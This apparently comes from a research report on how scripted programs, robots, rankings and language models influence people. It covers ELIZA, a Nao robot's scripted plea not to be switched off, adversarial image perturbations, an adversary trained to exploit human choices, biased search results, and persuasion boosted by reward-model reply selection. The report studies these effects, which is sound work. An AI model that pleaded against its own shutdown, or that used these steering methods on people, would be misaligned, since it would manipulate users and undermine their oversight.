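ELIZA worked from a script, a list of keywords and rules for turning a sentence containing one of them into a reply. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them. The largest script Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 had about 50 keywords.

Suppose a user types "My sister thinks I am lazy". The program looks up each word from left to right and makes fixed swaps ("my" becomes "your", "I" becomes "you" and "am" becomes "are"), which gives "your sister thinks you are lazy". "My", "I" and "am" are all keywords with their own rules, but the program uses the rules for "my" because it has a rank of 2 and the others have a rank of 0.

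The first of these rules begins with a template:

(0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0)

Each 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and /FAMILY stands for any word that the script labels as a family member. The template splits the sentence into five parts: an empty part, "your", another empty part, "sister", and "thinks you are lazy". The program then gives the next of four stock replies listed under the template, the first of which is "Tell me more about your family".

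If the user answers "My father agrees with her", the same template fits. The next stock reply is "Who else in your family" followed by the fifth part, so the program types "Who else in your family agrees with her". The program has only copied three words from the user's answer, but it seems to have followed the story.

When "my" is the highest-ranked keyword, the program also prepares and stores a second reply. If the user later types "It's hopeless", which contains no keyword, the program may use the stored reply: "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your sister thinks you are lazy". Otherwise it falls back on a remark such as "Please go on".

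Some of ELIZA's rules depend on guesses about people. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" above "I" because he thought that people who complain about everybody usually have someone in mind, and the program could then reply by asking who. He loosely called the script a model of certain aspects of the world. Weizenbaum knew a good deal about people, but the program had no such knowledge.

### What the users contributed

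Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption and credited the program with knowledge and insight it didn't have.

There is little evidence of how strongly ELIZA's users believed it was human. In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum says only that some people were very hard to convince that it was not. He doesn't say how many people used the program, for how long, or what he had told them about it. He suggested experiments in which researchers would gradually make the program worse while users believed a person was typing the replies, to find out when they stopped believing it, but he reported no results.

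IEEE Spectrum's *Why people demanded privacy to confide in the world's first chatbot* recounts that users also wanted to be alone with the program. According to one later account, Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the records of her conversations. Such stories are good evidence that people told ELIZA private things, but weaker evidence that they thought it understood, since someone might be just as angry if a colleague read their diary.

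### ELIZA against language models

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, measured how human ELIZA seems to people today. In each of 1,023 games, a judge messaged a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The players were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that judges could recognise a weak opponent. Two of the language models played both with and without a persona, a set of instructions to write like a shy 19-year-old who uses internet slang.

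| Machine | Undergraduates who judged it human | Online participants who judged it human | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |

Judges chose ELIZA as the human much less often than the half expected from random guessing, so they could usually tell it from a person. But they chose GPT-4o, a far more capable system, about as rarely. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA scored 22%, slightly above the 20% for the best version of GPT-3.5. Seeming human evidently depends on more than general ability, since GPT-4.5 did twice as well when instructed to write like a teenager.

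Many of the judges who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One noted its sarcasm, and another didn't think an AI would be so rude. These judges were comparing ELIZA with today's polite chatbots, which didn't exist in 1966. They also knew that one of their two partners was a machine and were trying to identify it. We therefore can't use the 23% to estimate how many of Weizenbaum's users took ELIZA for a person.

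### A robot that asked to stay on

A scripted machine can also influence people who know it is a machine. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching…*, tested 85 people, nearly all of them students, with a small humanoid robot called Nao. Each participant spent about ten minutes with the robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The researchers had written the robot's lines in advance, and an experimenter in another room chose which one came next. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with the others.

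A voice from a loudspeaker then told the participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot said "Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared it would not get light again. For the other 42, it stayed silent.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not. Those who heard the plea but switched the robot off waited an average of 10.0 seconds before doing so, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who heard no plea.

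Most of the extra delay came from people whose robot had kept to the task. They waited 14.4 seconds after the plea, compared with 6.2 seconds for people whose robot had chatted. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that a sudden show of fear clashed with the impression the businesslike robot had made, so some of the delay may have been puzzlement rather than reluctance. The times also varied widely (standard deviation 15.4 seconds), so a few very slow people could account for much of the average.

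The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether it would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the protest.

The participants knew cameras were filming them, and on average they rated the loudspeaker's message about midway between a request and a free choice. Some may therefore have switched the robot off because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Among people with strongly negative attitudes to robots, the plea made no difference to how long they waited.

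Pressure from an experimenter can easily outweigh sympathy for a robot. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which a robot took the place of the person who seemed to receive electric shocks. Although many participants were uncomfortable, all of them went up to the highest voltage, compared with 40% in the corresponding experiment with a person.

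More recent work suggests that a robot's effect also depends on the user. *It was Tragic* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Őrsi and colleagues in which people with positive attitudes to robots were more likely to comply with a robot's request to stay on. In its own experiment, people interpreted a robot's standard shutdown movement very negatively, so switching off a robot may feel unpleasant even without an explicit plea.

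### Following a faulty robot

People may also follow a machine because they assume it knows something. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and his colleagues at Georgia Tech tested this with a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot". A hidden researcher controlled the robot as it led each volunteer to a conference room. For half of the volunteers in the main experiment, it performed badly on the way. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes it going into the wrong room and travelling in a circle twice.

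The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through. All 26 volunteers in the final analysis followed the robot, whether or not it had performed badly before. According to Ubergizmo (2016), the team had recruited 30 people, but it excluded two for unrelated reasons, and two others stayed in the room.

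Georgia Tech reports 42 volunteers in total, so at most 16 took part in the follow-up tests of other kinds of failure. In those tests, people began to question the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The volunteers were mostly students and may not have felt in danger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered, including that people followed the robot to be polite or because they thought the experiment required it. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The experiment shows that people will follow a bad guide when an institution has put it in charge, but it doesn't distinguish trust in the robot from trust in the university.

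### Do people treat computers as people automatically?

In 2000 Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon proposed that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", without believing that computers are people. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises supporting experiments by Nass and his colleagues, in which people were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them and favoured computers on their own team, even when they denied that computers deserve such treatment.

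Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves explained this by evolution. For most of human history, only other humans showed rich social behaviour, so people could safely respond to signs of it at once. A computer that gives the same signs sets off the same response, much as a beer bottle attracts a beetle. But people have to understand the computer's messages before they can be polite about it, so this is not a receptor-level bias.

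The best-known test relies on people's tendency to rate someone more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when a third party does. In the original experiment, a computer taught students some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, and the others gave it 4.5.

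Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated this procedure with 132 people, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. The original comparison had only about 10 people in each group and found a difference of roughly 1.6 standard deviations. The replication had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, so it could have missed a small politeness effect but is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the original.

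Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to new technology and stop once they are used to it. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers daily mostly wrote documents and email, and had rarely used one that praised anyone. Other studies she cites fit this explanation, including one in which people talked with a chatbot for three weeks and rated it less likeable and believable with each conversation.

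The replication alone can't establish that explanation, because the first result may have been a fluke of a small sample. Heyselaar also notes that people now assume computers are connected, so her participants may have been equally polite on both machines.

Experiments with newer machines have had mixed results. In 2020 Leichtmann and Nitsch used a robot to test the idea behind Nass, Moon and Carney's *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), and their data did not support it. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human-sounding style. The style still made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original experiment. UC Santa Cruz's *Ph.D. candidate Elise Duffau co-authors article on voice assistant politeness* describes a 2025 article which found that people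 interpret polite phrases differently when they believe the speaker is artificial. This suggests that people take what they know about the speaker into account when they respond.

On balance, people respond socially to some machines, but less uniformly than Nass and Moon's theory implies, and familiarity probably weakens the response. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the response will persist for chatbots, at least while they are new, because chatbots give stronger social cues than desktop computers do.

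### Why a script can't choose what people believe

A fixed script can make people hesitate to switch off a robot, as Nao's did, or confide in a program, as ELIZA's did. It can also produce something like attachment. Participants whose robot had chatted with them liked it more, and those who liked it more felt more stress after deciding whether to switch it off, although this effect was small.

None of this lets the script steer anyone towards a particular belief. If the user with the critical sister objects "I am not lazy", ELIZA swaps the pronoun, finds a template that fits "you are" and types "Is it because you are not lazy that you came to me". The program can neither defend the sister's opinion nor argue against it, and any conclusion about being lazy is the user's own. Nao's plea was similarly limited to one request, and the robot had no second argument for the 30 people who reached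 for the button anyway.

Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, argued that how much understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose. Keeping someone talking needs very little understanding. His first paper had already sketched a program that would do more, by slowly building a model of what its user believes. If a user said he was unmarried and later mentioned a wife, the program would infer that he was probably widowed or divorced. It would eventually detect when users contradicted themselves, and Weizenbaum expected conversations with it to often turn into arguments.

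## Images, choices and rankings tuned to influence people

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules by guessing how people talk, and the program never improved on them. An optimiser doesn't need such guesses if it has data on how people respond, or a good enough substitute for a person to test outputs on. Researchers have used optimisers in this way to change what people see in a photograph and which button they press in a game. Ranking systems can also influence people by determining what they read first, without generating any text.

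### How to fool a network

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image as a set of numbers and calculates how likely the image is to belong to each of a list of categories. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the image, calculated to make the network choose the wrong category. To find one, a program works out whether raising or lowering each number slightly would make the wrong category more likely. It changes all the numbers a little in those directions and repeats the process, keeping each number within a set distance of its original value.

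Simple arithmetic shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose that a very simple classifier multiplies each number by either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results to get a score for "cat". Changing every number by 2 in the direction that helps raises the score by

150,528 × 0.001 × 2 ≈ 301

If the changes of 2 go in random directions, they mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about

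√150,528 × 0.001 × 2 ≈ 0.8

Real networks are more complicated, but they respond to very small changes in roughly this way. A perturbation that looks like faint noise can therefore affect a network far more than random noise of the same strength.

Nobody can do this calculation for a human brain, because nobody knows all its connections. However, a perturbation made for one network often fools another with a different design or different training images. A perturbation that fools several networks is more likely to fool a new one. This suggests that the perturbations exploit features that many systems use to recognise objects. People may use some of those features too.

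Early evidence on people was disputed. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Given a choice between the network's label and a random one, people picked the network's label 74% of the time, though seeing why a machine might call a blob a bagel is different from mistaking it for one. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When these researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

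### What people report seeing

A stricter test is whether a perturbation makes people misidentify an ordinary photograph. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made perturbations that fooled ten networks at once. They added a layer to each network that blurred the image toward its edges, as human eyes do. Thirty-eight people then saw each photograph for about 70 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and pressed a button to say whether it showed, for example, a cat or a dog.

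People made more mistakes when a perturbation pushed the image towards the wrong answer. To check that the perturbations were not just spoiling the picture, the team also added them upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but removed nearly all the effect on networks. People made fewer mistakes with these. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment of the same design and size, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

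Elsayed and colleagues also briefly showed people images for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the choices were cat and dog. People chose the answer that the perturbation favoured more than half the time. But the perturbations generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. Connections that run back from later visual areas to earlier ones may help people correct a first impression, and a very brief glimpse leaves the brain little time to use them.

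Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used weaker perturbations. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, each perturbed towards a different category. They might see two almost identical omelettes and have to say which looked more like a cat. With the weakest perturbations, which changed no pixel value by more than 2, people chose the version perturbed towards the category in the question 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose that version 85.3% of the time.

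The bias grew with stronger perturbations, but people still made few mistakes when they had to name what a single image showed. Such perturbations can influence a choice when people have no other basis for making it, and they shift only about 20 choices in every 1,000.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got much larger effects with a different kind of network, trained on adversarial images with their correct labels so that it learned to resist small perturbations. The changes that still fool such a network tend to be ones that people notice too. On Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, 119 people saw images for a fifth of a second and picked one of nine kinds of animal.

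With the strongest perturbations in the main range, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the network's perturbations targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from a standard network did not steer people toward the target animal. Showing the images for up to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how much the perturbations disrupted people's answers.

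If the strongest of these perturbations were spread evenly, each number would change by about 20 out of 255. That is more than the 16 that Veerabadran and colleagues allowed when people had unlimited time, but less than the 32 that they and Elsayed's team used when people saw the images only briefly. Size alone therefore can't explain the stronger effect. The network's training to resist perturbations seems to matter more.

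It is debatable whether these people were wrong about what they saw. A photograph of a dog with enough turtle-like features added is partly a picture of a turtle. Elsayed and colleagues could argue that their changes left the real category of each image intact, because people with time to look still identified it. That argument is weaker when most people report the new animal even when they have longer to look.

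Perturbations can also exploit differences between people. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded how each of 18 people read about 500 ambiguous handwritten digits, then adjusted a network to predict each person's answers. They used pairs of these networks to generate digits that one person should read as, say, a 3 and another as a 5. The two people split between the intended answers, whichever way round, about 3% more often than they did on the original digits. When they split, each person gave the answer intended for them about 12% more often. The gains are modest, but the method used only a few hundred answers per person and no theory of why people differ.

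### Images tuned to drive the brain

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) measured the brain's response directly in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They implanted electrodes in three macaques, in the last major area of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. On the first day they recorded the responses of about ten sites to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted a network to those responses and used it to design perturbations that would excite some sites without affecting the others. The next day they tested the perturbed photographs on the same monkey.

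The perturbations worked, though less well than the network predicted. They typically shifted activity in the intended direction by 2.7 times the standard deviation of the sites' normal responses, about two and a half times the size of the unintended changes. One site normally fired between 54 and 294 times per second, depending on the photograph, but averaged 514 times per second when the photographs were perturbed. Each photograph needed its own perturbation; the network predicted that no single pattern would have the desired effect on every image.

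The perturbed photographs looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers, who did not test what the monkeys perceived. They suggest that many different states of this brain area may correspond to much the same percept. If so, even a large change in the activity of these neurons may not change what an animal sees.

In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) used models fitted to brain scans of eight people to generate images meant to raise or lower activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. They then showed the images to six new people in a scanner. The images meant to raise activity mostly showed faces with strong expressions, and those meant to lower it showed buildings and vehicles.

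The first set raised the amygdala's response compared with neutral photographs, but no more than the best natural photographs the models had picked out. The second set did not lower it significantly. A supernormal stimulus, such as the red rod that gull chicks peck at, should produce a stronger response than anything natural, and these images did not. The main result was a brain response averaged over six people, which does not show whether any of them felt or decided anything differently.

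Some more dramatic claims rest only on predictions. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a model that predicts brain scans to generate images meant to excite a brain area that responds to faces. The model predicted about four times as much activity for the best image as for a photograph of a face. The researchers did this on a single consumer graphics card, but they did not show the image to anyone in a scanner. An optimiser can raise a model's prediction by exploiting the model's errors as well as by finding something the brain responds to, and distinguishing the two requires measuring actual brain responses.

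These image experiments are the strictest test of receptor-level bias in people, because the perturbations carry no message to understand or believe. They show that people have such biases and that a program can find them using a neural network in place of a person. But changing what people perceive or how their brains respond is different from changing their judgment. Elsayed et al. and Veerabadran et al. both raise the possibility that someone could make a politician's photograph look more or less trustworthy, but neither team tested it. Even if it worked, voters would have other reasons to trust or distrust the politician.

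### An opponent that practised on imitation people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a similar approach on choices. They wanted a program, which they called an adversary, that could steer people in simple games. Training it directly on people would have taken far too long, because it needed hundreds of thousands of practice moves. They therefore built it in three steps:

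1. They recorded people playing the game normally and trained a small network to predict each player's next move. The network keeps a running summary of what the player has done and seen so far.
2. They trained the adversary by trial and error against this imitation player. The adversary earned a reward whenever the imitation did what the researchers wanted.
3. They let the adversary play against new people. In two of the three games, the imitation network followed each person's real moves and passed its summary to the adversary, which used it to choose what to do next.

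In the first game, players repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and saw a smiley face if they had won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay, with the goal of making people prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square over the whole game, so it could not make the target pay more often.

The adversary got round this limit by timing the wins. It first let people win on the target, and once they had settled on it, it assigned wins to the other square, where they would probably miss them. Suppose, for example, that players choose the target 90% of the time when the other square is due to pay, and 70% of the time when the target is. On average they then see

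25 × 0.1 = 2.5 wins on the other square
25 × 0.7 = 17.5 wins on the target

The target square seemed to players to win seven times as often as the other, although both had the same number of wins. Some players tended to return to the target after trying the other square and not winning. In simulations, the adversary exploited this habit by assigning a win to the other square just after players left it.

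The second game tested self-control. Players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and received no information about how the player was doing. It placed more rare shapes near the end, when people in the training data had made more mistakes. Putting them all there would probably have failed, since players would have needed to stay alert only briefly.

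In the third game, the player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary determined how much to pay back. One version of the adversary was designed to maximize its own earnings. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round. Another version was designed to make both sides' total earnings equal.

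| Game | People who trained the imitation | People tested | Result with the adversary | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target 70% of the time | 50% with no preference |
| Space bar | 770 | 139 | 11.7 mistakes | 9.5 with shapes in random order |
| Investment, greedy version | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned significantly more | Random repayments |
| Investment, fair version | 232 | 155 | Significantly smaller gap in earnings | Random repayments |

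These programs are tiny. The imitation networks had between 3 and 10 units that carried the summary from one move to the next. Judging by the published design, the adversary for the first game had fewer than 20,000 parameters. The largest models that this report counts as small language models have 10 billion, about 500,000 times as many.

The adversary also had no concept of trust, boredom or habit. The imitation network had learned which moves tended to follow which events, and the adversary had learned which of its own actions led to moves that earned it a reward. A person can interpret its play in the investment game as winning trust and then betraying it, but the adversary needed only these learned patterns to play that way.

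The adversary did need the right data, however, because what it learned was specific to the opponent it trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a standard learning formula instead of imitation people. It got the formula to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but the imitation people only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on imitation people did even worse against the formula, at 55.2%.

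The imitation was not perfect either. In the first game, the adversary got 76.4% from imitation people and 70% from real ones. An adversary pushes players into situations that are rare in normal play, where the imitation had little data to learn from. Dezfouli and colleagues kept the imitation networks small partly to limit this problem.

The games also gave the adversary unusual power. Depending on the game, it controlled the wins, the order of the shapes or the repayments, and players could not ask anyone else for information. They had small sums at stake, and few had any reason to care which square they pressed. The results show that a very simple system can steer choices when it has good data and controls the feedback people receive, but not that it could get someone to act against a strong preference. The only beliefs it plausibly changed were about the game itself.

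### Search results in a chosen order

Search engines influence something closer to a considered belief, because people use them to find reasons. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. Participants used a mock search engine to read about election candidates. They could all open the same web pages, but the researchers ranked pages favouring one candidate first for some people and pages favouring the opponent first for others. The researchers fixed the order in advance, so the system needed even less ability than ELIZA.

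According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same line of research, biased results shifted the preferences of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters, with the highest figures in particular demographic groups. The researchers' usual measure is easy to misread because it is the relative increase in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports an increase of 44.1% in an experiment with 208 people. If 50 out of 100 people preferred the candidate before searching, about 72 would afterwards, so about 22 people in 100 would have changed sides.

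That is still a very large effect for about four minutes of searching, in which people opened an average of four pages. It came almost entirely from a worse opinion of the opponent, whose average impression rating fell from 7.07 to 4.42. The favoured candidate's rating fell only from 7.10 to 6.90.

*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* attributes the effect to what people learn from everyday searches. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the correct answer is nearly always at the top. People learn to trust the top results, even for questions that have no single correct answer. If so, the bias comes from a habit of trust rather than from perception. This habit usually serves people well, and bank customers listen when their bank calls for the same reason.

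Noticing the bias did not seem to protect people. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* reports that in one of the 2015 experiments, with more than 2,000 people, the 8.6% who recognised the bias shifted even further than the rest. But the researchers did not randomly assign who would notice, so people who read more of the results may have been both more likely to spot the bias and more affected by it.

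The main doubt is whether the effect would be as large outside the laboratory. Americans in the 2015 experiments read about an Australian election, so most of them knew little about the candidates and had no stake in the result. They used one source and stated their preference immediately afterwards, before friends, news or advertising could change it. The last experiment partly answers this objection because it involved undecided voters in India during the country's 2014 election. Amit Singhal, then head of search at Google, responded in *Politico* that the company had never reordered results to manipulate users, which does not address whether a biased ranking would work.

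### Field experiments on social feeds

Social media feeds let researchers study ranking among people who also have other sources of information. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta showed some consenting Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order for three months, instead of the order chosen by the platform's algorithm. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes, including their hostility to the other party, did not change significantly.

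In a study published in *Nature* the same year, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance, such as opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The unaltered feed may therefore have been less harmful than usual, making any benefit from changing it harder to detect.

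More recent experiments have found effects. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The extension moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. Seeing fewer of these posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by about the same amount. A language model identified the posts, but the participants read only what other users had written.

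This experiment targeted one kind of post that could plausibly affect one attitude, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. Two points is still a small change, and ten days is too short to show whether it would last or grow.

In a 2023 experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Those who switched away from it showed no comparable change in the other direction. Neither switch significantly affected which party people supported.

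The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after it was turned off. This may also help explain the 2020 results, since Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm from the feeds of people who had used it for years.

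## How persuasive small language models are

A language model can write its own arguments, whereas a ranking system can only choose among existing texts. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested 24 language models to find out how large a model has to be before its arguments change people's minds. The smallest had 70 million parameters. The largest were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret but which the team assumed to have at least 300 billion.

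The team gave the other 22 models the same short training in following instructions, so that differences in post-training would not hide the effect of size. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten political positions, such as abolishing the US electoral college. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults read one of these messages, a human-written message, or nothing, then rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100.

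A model of average size for the sample, about 38 billion parameters, shifted its readers' views by 5.8 percentage points. Two much smaller models, Qwen1.5-7B (7 billion parameters) and Llama-2-13B (13 billion), persuaded people about as well as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

Across all the models, persuasion rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in size therefore adds

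1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points

whether it takes a model from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion or from 10 billion to 100 billion. On this line, a model with 7 billion parameters should trail one with 300 billion by nearly 5 points, yet Qwen1.5-7B did not significantly trail either of the two largest models. Much of the slope probably comes from the smallest models, which often failed to write a usable argument.

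### The coherence floor

To find out why larger models did better, the researchers gave each message one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 points or less had no estimated effect on readers, while persuasion rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasion.

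These results suggest that a model needs some minimum capability to persuade anyone, and that beyond this minimum, extra size makes a single message little more persuasive. ELIZA would almost certainly fall below the minimum, because it can repeat a user's topic but can't argue for a side. A model with 7 billion parameters can exceed it. The largest models in the study already scored a perfect 3, so they could not improve on this measure.

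The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they advise treating its conclusion as tentative. They could not assign coherence to models at random, so something else that changes with model size may explain part of the result. PNAS later published the study as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*.

### Size matters more in conversation

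In a conversation, a model must also answer objections and keep finding new things to say. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Those with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

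The team measured scale by the amount of computation used in training, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of text. It estimated how much persuasion rises when that computation increases tenfold:

| Models compared | Gain per tenfold increase (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
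| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The second row gives the cleanest estimate of the effect of size. Llama-3.1-405B took about 50 times as much computation to train as Llama-3.1-8B, so it should be more persuasive by about

1.83 × log₁₀ 50 ≈ 3.1 points

That is a substantial advantage, given that a typical conversation moves people by about 9 points. Small models can persuade people in conversation, but size matters more there than the single-message study suggests.

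Post-training can affect persuasiveness more than size does. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size. Across all models, a hundredfold increase in training computation is estimated to add only 3.2 points. Training computation is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a finished model is, which matters for laws that use it as a threshold.

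Comparisons between generations of models are less informative. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies that compared models with human persuaders. They found no overall difference between models and people, and no significant difference between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families. But they had only 12 results, three to five for each family, so the GPT-3 family could have been a quarter of a standard deviation less persuasive than the GPT-4 family without the analysis detecting it.

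The older models had also mostly written single messages, while several of the newer ones held conversations. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for this and for the topic, the GPT-3 family appeared more persuasive than the GPT-4 family. They warn that their analysis may be fitting noise because it includes so many factors and so few results.

Some evidence suggests a larger role for general ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises experiments on nine controversial topics in which more capable models were much better at shifting opinions. Weaker models often strengthened the participant's original view instead. This fits the idea that persuasion requires a minimum level of capability, but it also suggests that the minimum may be higher in a debate than in a short essay.

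### A small model with a large judge

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make Llama-3.1-8B more persuasive, first by training it to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage of the study. Across this model and Llama-3.1-405B, the training increased persuasion by only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

A reward model worked much better. At each turn, the small model generated at least 12 possible replies, the reward model predicted how far each would move the person, and the system sent the reply with the highest prediction. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, similar to the 8.6 points for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

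Selecting replies this way requires both varied replies and accurate predictions of their effects. Suppose the effects of the possible replies at one turn follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 12 replies would then be, on average, 1.63 points better than a typical one. Selecting with perfect predictions would gain all of that, but predictions that have a correlation of 0.5 with the real effects would gain only about 0.8 points. The gain would also halve if the replies were half as varied. Models with their developers' own post-training tend to give replies that are more alike, and the team suggests that this is why the reward model added only 0.63 points to them on average.

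The judge in this experiment was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on 56,283 conversations with people. Llama-3.1-8B is small, but the system that matched GPT-4o also included this second GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg describes very small models as "fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". That description is easy to misread, because the difference came from fine-tuning the judge rather than Llama.

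The small model needed a reward model to pick its replies at every turn, whereas a cuckoo chick hatches with a call already shaped by natural selection. The experiment shows that a small model can write replies as persuasive as GPT-4o's if something else picks them out, but not that it can pick them out itself. It did not test a small reward model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reward model's size and how much from the data. The adversary that steered people's choices between two squares was tiny, but it too depended on records of how hundreds of people had behaved.

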